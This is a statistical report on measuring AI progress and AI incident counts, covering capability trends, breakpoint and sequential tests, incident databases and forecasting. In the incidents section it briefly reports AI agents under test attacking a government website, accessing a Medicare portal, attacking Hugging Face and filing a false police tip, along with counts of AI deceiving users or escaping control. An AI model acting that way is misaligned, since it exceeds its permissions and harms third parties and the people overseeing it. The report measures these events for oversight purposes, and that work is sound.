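
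### The break in 2024

On real data, Ho and colleagues' detector put the breakpoint in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That ratio of about 1.96 was just below the threshold of 2, so the detector did not flag an acceleration. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the breakpoint to mid-2024.

Epoch AI reported nearly the same result as a finding. It extended its index back to December 2021 and found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. In the accompanying data insight, it puts the acceleration at 90% and also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. A ratio of 1.9 can count as "no alarm" or "almost twice as fast", depending on the threshold chosen.

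Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better method. Instead of asking whether one broken line beats one straight line, the report compares eight curves by how well they predict later models:

1. Fit each curve to the early part of the series.
2. Predict all models released in the next six months and record the errors.
3. Add one observation to the early part and repeat.

The eight curves include a straight line, a line with a breakpoint, several curves that accelerate continuously, and separate lines for reasoning and conventional models. A curve that bends to follow noise tends to predict badly, so this procedure penalises some of the overfitting that a search for breakpoints encourages. Epoch AI also dropped observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether the best curve changed. It calls this an approximate check, not a formal test.

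Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capability index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as conventional models. On any single measure, however, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

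A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, which is based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not focused on in recent training. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. The measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error, and they include many of the same models. The three measures are good evidence of a speed-up in those fields, but not three independent confirmations that AI in general has sped up.

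Progress may also have changed speed more than once. One commenter under *METR Time Horizons* sees three phases in METR's horizons at an 80% success rate: stagnation after GPT-4, fast growth while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. If so, the speed-up was temporary, and a line with one breakpoint would show the higher level it left behind as a lasting change in speed. Fitting two breakpoints takes even more data than fitting one, and a series of 14 models provides little.

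### One strong model

Anthropic monitors its own progress by computing slope ratios from scores on AECI, its version of Epoch AI's index. AECI includes internal benchmarks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety rules for increasingly capable models, treats a twofold speed-up as a "dramatic acceleration".

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier trend. The system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, compared the slope of the trend before and after each of three breakpoints. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3. With a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

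Such a wide range is almost inevitable when the evidence for a new slope is one model. If the old line passes through the breakpoint and a single new model lies some distance above it, then

ratio = 1 + excess/(old slope × time since the breakpoint)

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, and the old line rises by 2.3 points in that time. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the ratio of the new slope to the old is therefore 1 + 5.8/2.3, or about 3.6. Anthropic's own fit, with somewhat different inputs, gave a higher ratio for this breakpoint. The table shows the ratio for the same 5.8-point excess with earlier breakpoints.

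| Time from breakpoint to new model | Slope ratio | Effect of a two-point score error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 | ±0.9 |
| 4.4 months (from Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.2 | ±0.4 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | ±0.3 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | ±0.1 |

A two-point error is quite plausible. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90% intervals for the strongest 2026 models are about six points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Anthropic's index uses different benchmarks, so its errors may be smaller or larger.

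Even a perfectly measured score for Mythos Preview could not show whether progress has sped up, because one point above the old trend line could reflect either a one-off jump or a steeper slope. Later models' scores would run parallel to the old line if Anthropic had only trained a much larger model than usual, but would rise further and further above it if research itself had sped up.

The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, gave a little information about this. It came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old line. Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation because it did not beat Mythos Preview and so set no record. Including it, with the line still fixed at Opus 4.6, would lower the ratio from 3.6 to 2.3.

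Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the old line, which is roughly as compatible with a doubling of the slope as with no change, because a line with twice the old slope is only 2.6 points above the old one 70 days after the breakpoint. The score is strong evidence only against the ratio of 3.6, which would have put the model nearly seven points above the old line. Opus 4.7 may also have been a smaller model than Mythos Preview, in which case its score is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's best methods could achieve.

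Anthropic denied that AI had doubled its pace of progress and attributed the jump to human research, without giving details. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a roughly 40-fold increase in staff productivity, far more than the fourfold gain an informal staff poll suggested. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. A slope ratio measures only how fast scores rise, so it cannot settle this disagreement about the cause.

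Surveys are weak evidence too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the staff survey in the report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

### Later estimates for Anthropic

By the autumn, the estimates were based on more than one model. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR followed in November with an estimate of 1.9, which also covers unreleased models.

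These figures are much steadier than the range from April, but METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analyzed the data in other ways. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

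Unreleased models add information, but a fair comparison needs the same kind of date for every model. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Models are released some time after training ends, so dating these three by the end of training and older models by release would make recent progress look too fast. If scores rise 15 points a year, dating a model two months early puts it 2.5 points above the trend line.

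Epoch AI's public data allow a rough outside check. Its reasoning line has 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, seven of them released after 1 October 2025. Taking METR's date as a fixed breakpoint avoids a new search. The results depend heavily on the first model:

| Models included | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Ratio | Ordinary p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 1.35 | 0.08 |
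| Without o1-mini | 10.3 | 17.8 | 1.72 | 0.006 |

With all 13 models, the 95% interval for the ratio is 0.95 to 1.9, which includes no change (a ratio of 1) near the low end and METR's estimate for Anthropic near the high end. o1-mini makes the early slope steep because it scored six points below o1, which followed three months later. Leaving it out turns a weak result into a strong one, but there is no clear reason to do so other than its effect on the fit. The p-values also assume that the scores are independent, although the scores come from overlapping benchmarks. The public data somewhat favour a further speed-up across the industry, probably smaller than the one METR reports at Anthropic.

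Fits to record-setting models can also miss a slowdown at the end of the series. No model on Epoch AI's list from 10 June to 13 August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, while the trend line rose by 2.5 points. Since none of those models set a record, none affected the slope. One strong release can close such a gap, but until it arrives the fitted line overestimates the current frontier. To address this, Epoch AI's April report also analysed the best available score on each day.

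The estimated speed-up depends as much on the baseline as on the recent models. METR compares Anthropic's recent progress with a period that began in March 2024, just before the break that Epoch AI found. Infobae reports that METR cautioned that this baseline may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's index gives that little support, since progress was faster in most of that period than in the years before it. If the baseline was slow only for Anthropic, some of its 1.9 ratio may reflect the company catching up with its rivals, which would fit the lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers.

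METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. METR bases this guess on interviews and internal data, and on its confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It considers the staff polls very weak evidence, although employees in October reported working up to 12 times as fast with the latest model.

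In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis.

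### Looking again with every release

Testing for an acceleration after every new system card raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one. Successive tests of a growing series share most of their data, so the false-alarm rate rises more slowly, reaching about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests in the standard case. It keeps rising with further tests, and an analyst who never stops testing will eventually find a "significant" change even if the trend has not changed.

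Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a clinical trial before it ends. One solution is to use a stricter significance level at every look. For ten looks, a level of about 0.011 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Another solution is to start with a very strict level and relax it later, which makes it hard to declare an acceleration on the first model or two.

In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the analyst calculates after each observation how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops once this ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, the upper limit is 0.90/0.05, or 18. One such test compares no change in Anthropic's slope with a doubling from Opus 4.6 onwards. With errors of 1.8 points, Mythos Preview alone gives a likelihood ratio of 26, enough to declare a doubling,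 and Opus 4.7 lowers it only to about 20. With errors of 3 points, the ratio after both models is 3, which is not enough to decide between the hypotheses. The result also assumes that the breakpoint was chosen in advance and that a one-off jump was impossible.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does not need a breakpoint. Factories use it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment:

Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + zₖ − 0.5)

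Here zₖ is the number of standard deviations by which model k exceeds the old line. Small excesses add up, and the sum returns to zero when models keep falling below the line. If the alarm is set at 4, the errors are independent and normal, and the line is known, false alarms occur about once in 340 models. Using errors of 1.8 points again, the sum is 2.7 after Mythos Preview and 2.8 after Opus 4.7, so there is no alarm yet. One more model far above the line would trigger it, while two or three models on the line would bring the sum down.

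If an evaluator changes the benchmarks or starts to include unreleased models, the errors no longer come from the process that a sequential test assumes, and no sequential method can correct for that. The developer or evaluator would have to write down the measure, the rule for including models and the alarm level before the next release, and then report the result of every test, including those that found nothing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was suitably cautious in May 2026 when it said it was too early to tell whether AI progress on cyber tasks was following a new trend.

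### How long to wait

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about whether global warming recently sped up, as many people concluded from the record heat of 2023. Beaulieu and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, fitted models with breakpoints to four global temperature records from 1850 to 2023 and found no change in the warming rate after the 1970s in most of the records. They calculated that the rate would have to increase by at least 55% for the change to be detectable, so a smaller surge could have been under way.

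Reasoning models in Epoch AI's data have set a record about every 53 days. The table applies the same calculation to AI, assuming that the old slope of 14 points a year and the breakpoint are known exactly. It shows how long it would take to detect a change in slope with 80% power in a single two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True slope ratio | Errors of 1.8 points | Errors of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
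| 2 | 3 records, about 5 months | 4 records, about 7 months |
| 1.4 | 5 records, about 9 months | 7 records, about 12 months |

These are minimum times, because in practice the analyst also has to estimate the old slope. In the check on Epoch AI's 13 models, doing so more than doubles the standard error of the change in slope, from about 1.0 to 2.3 points a year. This is why the interval for the change still includes zero, even with seven records after October 2025. More releases will reduce the uncertainty in the new slope, but the estimate of the old slope will still rest on the six records before the breakpoint.

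## Trends in counts of AI incidents

Incident totals come without uncertainty intervals, so an analyst needs a model of how much they vary by chance. Analysts usually start with the Poisson model, which predicts that variation from the count itself.

### Comparing two yearly totals

If events happen independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the probability of exactly k events in one year is

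P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ/k!

The variance of this distribution equals its mean, so a year with an expected total of 149 has a standard deviation of √149, or about 12.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual review from a Stanford University institute, counts 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024. That was 56.4% more than a year earlier, which puts 2023 at 149. If the rate had not changed, each of the 382 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 233 to 149 is about 0.00002. This calculation is exact for Poisson counts of any size, and a quick approximation gives nearly the same answer:

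z = (b − a)/√(a + b) = 84/√382 = 4.3

A rank test cannot detect a trend in the same two totals, because its two-sided p-value is 1 whether the second total is 150 or 150,000. The Poisson test can provide strong evidence from two totals only because it relies on an assumption about how much noise they contain.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents in 2025, a further rise of 55% from 2024 (z = 5.3). The series now has three annual totals, which are still too few for a rank test.

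### Counts that come in clusters

AI incidents are rarely independent. One election can prompt a dozen faked videos, and one successful scam attracts imitators. This makes counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts (overdispersion). If the true variance is φ times the mean, z shrinks by a factor of √φ. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is not significant at the 5% level if φ exceeds 4.8.

| Variance relative to Poisson (φ) | p, 2023 to 2024 | 95% interval for the rise, 2023 to 2024 | p, 2024 to 2025 |
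|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 27% to 92% | 0.0000001 |
| 2.4 | 0.006 | 14% to 115% | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.055 | −1% to 148% | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.17 | −18% to 200% | 0.09 |

Recent additions to the database suggest that values of φ well above 1 are realistic. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), written by one of the database's editors, describes the 148 entries added between May and July 2026. According to the roundup, reports of faked media around Kosovo's election prompted a search back through the local press. By their titles, 15 of the 148 entries come from Kosovo. If clusters arrive independently, φ is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of incidents. Treating the Kosovo entries as one cluster and the other 133 as single incidents gives a φ of (15² + 133)/148, or 2.4. Treating eight robotaxi incidents, which the editors added at about the same time, as a second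 cluster raises φ to 2.8.

Overdispersion also arises when the rate fluctuates. Suppose that media attention and the editors' available time push the recorded rate up or down by a typical 14% from year to year, with no lasting trend. At about 190 incidents a year, this fluctuation alone makes the variance of the annual count 4.8 times the Poisson value. Recording more incidents does not help, because the fluctuation grows in proportion to the total.

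Estimating φ requires repeated counts under similar conditions, or enough years to measure the scatter around a trend. Three totals are far too few. The totals 149, 233 and 362 happen to lie almost exactly on a curve of 56% annual growth, so a naive estimate would show less variation than the Poisson model predicts. An analyst with so few totals should report the result for several values of φ, as in the table.

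### After zero events

The rarest and most serious incidents often have a count of zero, which does not mean that the risk is zero. If events occur at a rate r per unit of observation, the probability of seeing none in n units is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that a count of zero leaves plausible:

r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

An AI agent that causes no incident in 300 independent test runs could still have a true incident rate of 1% per run. At that rate, a million runs a year in real use would produce 10,000 incidents. The 1% upper bound assumes that the test runs resemble real use and that the evaluator would notice an incident.

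In a database, the bound applies only to recorded events. If a given kind of event has no entries for five years, the upper bound on its recorded rate is 0.6 a year. If only one in ten such events is recorded, the upper bound on the true rate is six a year.

Claimed rises also often start from zero. If one year has no incidents and the next has b, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵇ, so b must be at least six to reach the 5% level. If four years pass without an incident and the fifth has two, the one-sided p-value is (1/5)², or 0.04. However, people tend to run this test because two incidents have just made the news, and the p-value isn't adjusted for that choice of when to test.

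### Harm, use and recording

Even a rise far beyond chance may not be a rise in harm. A recorded total is roughly a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

If AI use and the share of incidents recorded each grew by 25% in a year, and harm per use stayed the same, the database's total would rise by 56%, as it did in 2024. No incident database measures use, so the totals cannot separate growth in use from changes in recording or in harm per use. Growth in use alone would still mean more people harmed, which matters to a regulator planning capacity.

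The share of incidents that gets recorded depends first on journalists. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) cites Atherton's view that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those to the database. Editors then check each submission. According to Stanford HAI, this improves the records but slows additions and favours English-language media and prominent cases.

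The editors' efforts to correct this imbalance make the series less consistent over time. Atherton ran concentrated searches of Balkan news sources between February and April 2026, before the work on Kosovo. Entries about political manipulation rose from 16 in the batch that included results from the Balkan searches to 25 in the next. But 14 of the 25 came from Kosovo, and without them the number would have fallen to 11. Since the earlier batch was also affected by concentrated searches, neither number is a clean measure of political manipulation. Atherton warns against treating such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurred.

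A gap in collection can have the opposite effect. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project published on the database's blog, attributes the low intake of reports in 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not a true decline in incidents. Growth measured from 2022 is therefore likely to be overstated, including two figures in Booth's article, annual growth of 50% from 2022 to 2024 and an eightfold rise since 2022 in reports of malicious actors using AI. The project also cautions that the total number of incidents can't be extrapolated from the database.

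Definitions are another source of inconsistency. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident as of July 2025. Incidents also vary widely in size, but each adds one to the total. In the May–July batch, one entry concerns an automated system that skipped and misread graduates' names at a ceremony, and another concerns more than 8,000 Discord users banned by mistake.

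Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the official reporting systems. With coverage that high, better reporting could raise the total by at most a tenth, so it could not explain a rise of 56%. There is no comparable estimate for AI incidents. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of missing cases from the overlap between two lists, a method called capture–recapture. If one list has 300 cases, another has 400 and 100 appear on both, the estimated total is 300 × 400/100, or 1,200. For AI incidents, this method would probably give too low a total, because the main lists draw on the same news and so overlap more than independent lists would.

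### Totals that keep growing

An incident can enter the database months or years after it happened. In early 2026, Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* reported 346 incidents for 2025. The AI Index later reported 362. Of the 148 entries that the editors added between May and July 2026, 41 are for incidents dated 2025, which would bring that year's total to at least 403 if the editors have not merged or removed any other entries.

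| Incident date | Entries added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | 56 |
| January–April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| Before 2025 | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

Reporting lag makes the count for the latest period too low. A chart of incidents by date therefore tends to level off or fall at the end, and a rank test counts that artificial fall as real inversions. The fairest remedy is to compare counts taken the same length of time after each period ended. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported 233 incidents for 2024, and the 2026 edition reported 362 for 2025, so each count dates from a few months after its year ended. Comparing 233 with the later count of 403 for 2025 would exaggerate the growth, because the 2025 count would include several more months of late entries.

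A comparable figure for 2026 will not exist until 2027. Counts of newly added entries are available sooner, but they mostly measure how much work the editors did. Atherton's November 2025 roundup covers 101 new entries over three months, the February 2026 roundup 108, the May roundup 109 and the August roundup 148. Only 38% of the entries in the August roundup describe events from the three months it covers. Four values are too few to reach significance at the 5% level in a two-sided rank test, even if every value is higher than the last. Under the Poisson model, the increase from 109 to 148 has a p-value of 0.018, or 0.14 without the 15 Kosovo entries.

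Incident dates also contain errors. Of the 144 dated entries in that batch, 18 fall on the first day of a month, nearly four times as many as expected by chance, and two of these are dated 1 January 2020. Many of the 18 are probably placeholders for events whose exact date is unknown. They matter little for yearly totals but could distort a monthly or daily series.

### When an incident happened and when it became known

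Counting incidents by disclosure date instead of event date can reverse a trend. During 2026, AI companies and outside investigators disclosed several cases in which agents being tested or trained had acted on real computer systems. The table lists five. Most of the dates come from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and those for the Australian case come from the law firm Fladgate's newsletter, *AI Round-Up* (2026).

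| Incident | Happened | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt on a Canadian government website | 28 May | 28 September | 123 days |
| Second attempt on the same website | 9 June | 28 September | 111 days |
| Access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | 23 September | about 3 months |
| Attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days |
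| False tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |

Three of these incidents occurred between April and June and two between July and September, but none was disclosed in the earlier quarter and four were disclosed in the later one. A reader following the news would have seen a sudden outbreak, although the incidents were spread fairly evenly across the two quarters. Five incidents are too few to establish a trend by either date, and the list is incomplete. The investigators could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to a particular company.

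An incident can have more than two dates. According to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, Anthropic discovered the July police tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, two days before the public disclosure. A series that tracks how often agents misbehave needs the event date. The discovery date is more useful for judging how well companies monitor their agents, because the delay between the event and its discovery measures how long the problem went unnoticed.

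Disclosures also arrive in batches, which adds to overdispersion. Last Week in AI (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed nine misalignment incidents. If incidents became public only in groups of nine, the variance of the count would be nine times the Poisson value.

The number of past incidents found depends on how hard people look. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight*, reports that OpenAI's review of unauthorised access by its agents covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Few earlier periods can have been searched on that scale, so comparisons with them will overstate the rise. The threshold for counting an incident matters even more. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable.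 The nine disclosed incidents and these tens of thousands of cases are counts of different things, so a series that switched from one to the other would be meaningless.

Reporting rules are also changing. On 10 October 2026, a new White House task force told AI companies to report out-of-control agents to the federal authorities immediately, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. If ten incidents happen every month and companies have been disclosing them three months late, a switch to immediate disclosure would produce 40 disclosures in the month they clear the backlog, with no rise in incidents. Analysts will need to treat October 2026 as a possible break in any series based on disclosures.

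### Sorting incidents with a language model

A total count also hides differences between kinds of harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the database's reports and classify each incident by risk category, cause and severity. MIT reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness fell over the period.

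Shares have an advantage over totals because they stay the same if media coverage of every kind of incident doubles. But they change when recording improves in only one category, as it did for political manipulation because of the search in Kosovo. The tracker also has 24 subcategories, so a few could rise or fall steadily over five years by chance.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the classifier on ten incidents. Two expert reviewers classified the incidents independently, then agreed on a joint answer, which the researchers compared with the answers of eight language models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two reviewers scored only 0.31 with each other on severity of harm and 0.56 on risk level under the EU AI Act. On severity, cause and broad risk category, several models agreed with the joint answer at least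 as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On the EU risk levels, half of the models agreed with the joint answer less than chance would predict, until the researchers revised the instructions.

The test included only ten incidents, so reclassifying one changes the exact-match score by ten percentage points, and the score is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy. The low agreement between the reviewers may matter more. A claim that serious incidents are rising depends on judging seriousness consistently, and two experts who read the same reports often disagreed.

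Random misclassification usually makes a change look smaller. Suppose a category's true share rises from 10% to 30%, and the classifier recognises 80% of the incidents that belong there but wrongly includes 5% of the others. The measured share then rises from 12.5% to 27.5%, so a threefold increase looks like a 2.2-fold one. Changing the classifier partway through a series could also create a false jump. MIT plans to avoid this by reclassifying the whole database with the new model and instructions.

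The tracker's developers are also looking for better ways to interpret the counts. Booth reports that Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, is working with the AI Incident Database and a group at Arcadia Impact on a framework that borrows techniques from disease surveillance. Health agencies also have to infer the course of an outbreak from late and incomplete reports, and their counts rise when doctors test more patients.

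### Other counts from 2026

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs in Britain, counts cases in which AI systems deceive users, ignore instructions or escape control. It recorded 306 cases in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year so far, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Under the Poisson model, the rise from June to July has a z-score of 6.9, and it would be statistically insignificant only if the true variance were at least 12 times the Poisson variance.

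July was a high month, but much of the near-doubling comes from comparing it with June, which was unusually low at 158 cases. If the total of 1,664 runs to the end of July, the months before June averaged at least 240 cases. Even if it also includes August, the other months averaged about 200.

The observatory collects its cases from posts on X, and software developers wrote most of those it recorded this year, according to Eastern Eye (2026). It can count a case only if somebody notices the behaviour, recognises it as significant and posts about it. The observatory therefore considers its figures an undercount. They probably are, but the trend is uncertain, because news of the attack on Hugging Face in mid-July could have prompted developers to post about behaviour they would previously have ignored. The AI Incident Database recorded no similar surge. It added 12 entries on agents and cybersecurity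 between February and April and 11 between May and July, though Atherton notes that several important cases from late July missed the cutoff.

The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news reports in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, against a six-month average of 326, according to the 2026 AI Index. That peak is six Poisson standard deviations above the average, so the monthly counts are either strongly overdispersed or rising quickly. Part of the peak may be due to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which began producing sexualised images of real people in late December, at a rate of 6,700 an hour by one estimate in Booth's article. These images could count as one incident or thousands, depending on the counting rule.

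The 2026 AI Index notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both show a sharp increase in reported incidents. Both rely on the news, so a change in coverage could explain both increases. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share accounts for growth in AI coverage, but the volume of coverage measures attention to AI rather than use of it. The share could fall while harm rose if coverage of new products and investment grew faster than coverage of incidents.

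A rise in one count can also add an incident to another. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for example, is an entry in the monitor based on a news story about the observatory's July figures. The OECD monitor's totals also vary between copies of its page. A copy whose top entry is dated 14 September 2026 gives about 17,629 incidents and hazards. Another, whose top entry is dated 16 September, gives about 17,048, although different search settings could explain the drop.

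A survey by the AI Index and McKinsey asks organisations about their own experience, so it doesn't depend on media coverage and has a known denominator. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported at least one AI incident. Among those, the share that had three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent in a small group of organisations instead of spreading to new ones. The survey relies on what managers know and are willing to report. The rise from 30% to 50% is also much less certain than the 8% figure, because it is based only on the small part of the sample that reported incidents.

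### A forecast of incidents in 2030

In January 2026 a team at a forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to predict that recorded incidents would be 6 to 11 times as numerous by 2030. The team fitted a Poisson regression to yearly totals from the 1990s to 2025. In this model the expected total grows by a constant factor each year, with a different factor after 2021. The team gave recent years extra weight so that the model would respond quickly if growth sped up. It also scaled up the incomplete total for the latest year, based on the usual monthly pattern, to allow for reporting lag. A separate logistic regression divided the forecast among seven risk categories, with more weight on categories that had recently surged. The team ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to produce a 90% prediction interval.

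The forecast implies growth of 43% to 62% a year for five years. The totals for 2024 and 2025 grew by 56% and 55%, so the model essentially projects the latest growth rate forward. This is partly because it gives recent years more weight and has a break in 2021, which the team chose after seeing the later rise. The 2022 gap in collection also falls near the start of the new slope and makes it steeper. The heavier weights on recent years leave fewer effective data points than the series contains.

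To test the method, the team trained the model on earlier years, predicted 2022 to 2024, and compared its predictions with a simple baseline that carried the recent average forward. The model did not beat the baseline in every year, even though such a baseline is bound to lag behind a rising series. It did much better than the baseline in 2024, when incidents surged, and the team argues that this matters most. That is reasonable for a warning system, but it is only one year of evidence. The team also used the errors from this test to tune the model's uncertainty, so the test cannot independently confirm that the 90% interval is wide enough.

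The test was probably easier than a real forecast would have been. In 2021, nobody could have known that a new growth rate was beginning, and there would have been almost no data to estimate it from. A stricter test would use only information available at the time to set the break, the weights and the growth limits.

The predictions for individual categories are less certain than the prediction for the total. The team expects malicious misuse, misinformation and system safety failures to grow fastest. But Booth, using the MIT classification, reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. A model that predicts more growth in categories that surged recently will keep doing so for a while after a surge ends.

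The team says that it forecasts recorded incidents, not harm, and that its model assumes growth without a ceiling. It also notes that one person compiled half of the database's reports, which suggests a limit on recording that the model leaves out. Starting from 362 incidents in 2025, the forecast implies roughly 2,200 to 4,000 in 2030. The editors added 466 entries in the year to July 2026, so for the forecast to come true they would have to work five to nine times as fast or automate much of the work, which would change what the database records. The forecast can be checked as early as 2027. Steady growth at its rates would put the 2026 total between about 520 and 585, if counted at the same time after the end of the year as the 362 for 2025.

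## Forecasting from a handful of points

A rank test can show that the worked series is rising, but forecasting next year's time horizon requires a rate of growth, which the test doesn't estimate. The slope gives that rate, though growth may not keep the same shape. The forecast also needs a margin of error, which depends on whether departures from the trend fade or persist.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

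Suppose a model scores well above the trend. If the evaluator happened to pick tasks that suited the model, the next model will probably score closer to the old trend. If the developer found a better training method, later models will use it too, and their scores will all be higher than the old trend predicted.

Lucky tasks fit the usual regression model, in which independent errors scatter around a fixed line. The variance of a forecast for date t* is then

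Var = σ²[1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement around the line and n is the number of measurements. The 1 in the brackets is the error in the future measurement itself. The other two terms come from uncertainty about the line, and they shrink as measurements accumulate.

Lasting improvements fit a random walk with drift. Each period's value equals the previous value plus a steady drift μ plus a random shock that never fades. The forecaster starts from the latest value and adds the estimated drift for each period ahead. That estimate is the average of the observed changes, and the values in between cancel out of the sum:

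μ̂ = (last value − first value)/T

Here T is the time the series covers. The error variance of μ̂ is σ²/T, where σ is now the standard deviation of one period's shock. Forecasting h periods ahead multiplies the error in μ̂ by h, and h new shocks arrive in the meantime, so

Var = σ²(h + h²/T)

The two terms are equal when h = T, when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. The table shows the resulting standard errors as multiples of σ. Because σ has a different meaning in each model, the values can be compared only within a column.

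| Data | Fixed line, 1 year ahead | Fixed line, 5 years ahead | Random walk, 1 year ahead | Random walk, 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 yearly measurements over 5 years | 1.37 | 2.09 | 1.10 | 3.16 |
| 51 measurements over the same 5 years | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.10 | 3.16 |
| 11 yearly measurements over 10 years | 1.19 | 1.41 | 1.05 | 2.74 |

Measuring ten times as often cuts the five-year error around a fixed line by about 40%, but it doesn't reduce the error for the random walk, because it doesn't lengthen the span of the series. The extra values still help to estimate σ. If each measurement has its own error, extra evaluations near the start and end of the series also help, because they establish those two levels more accurately.

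Forecasts for the worked series depend heavily on the choice of error model. Those in the table start from the series' last point, in November 2025, and account for the uneven gaps between releases.

| | Fixed line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 153 days | 151 days |
| Forecast for 24 November 2026 | 25 hours | 28 hours |
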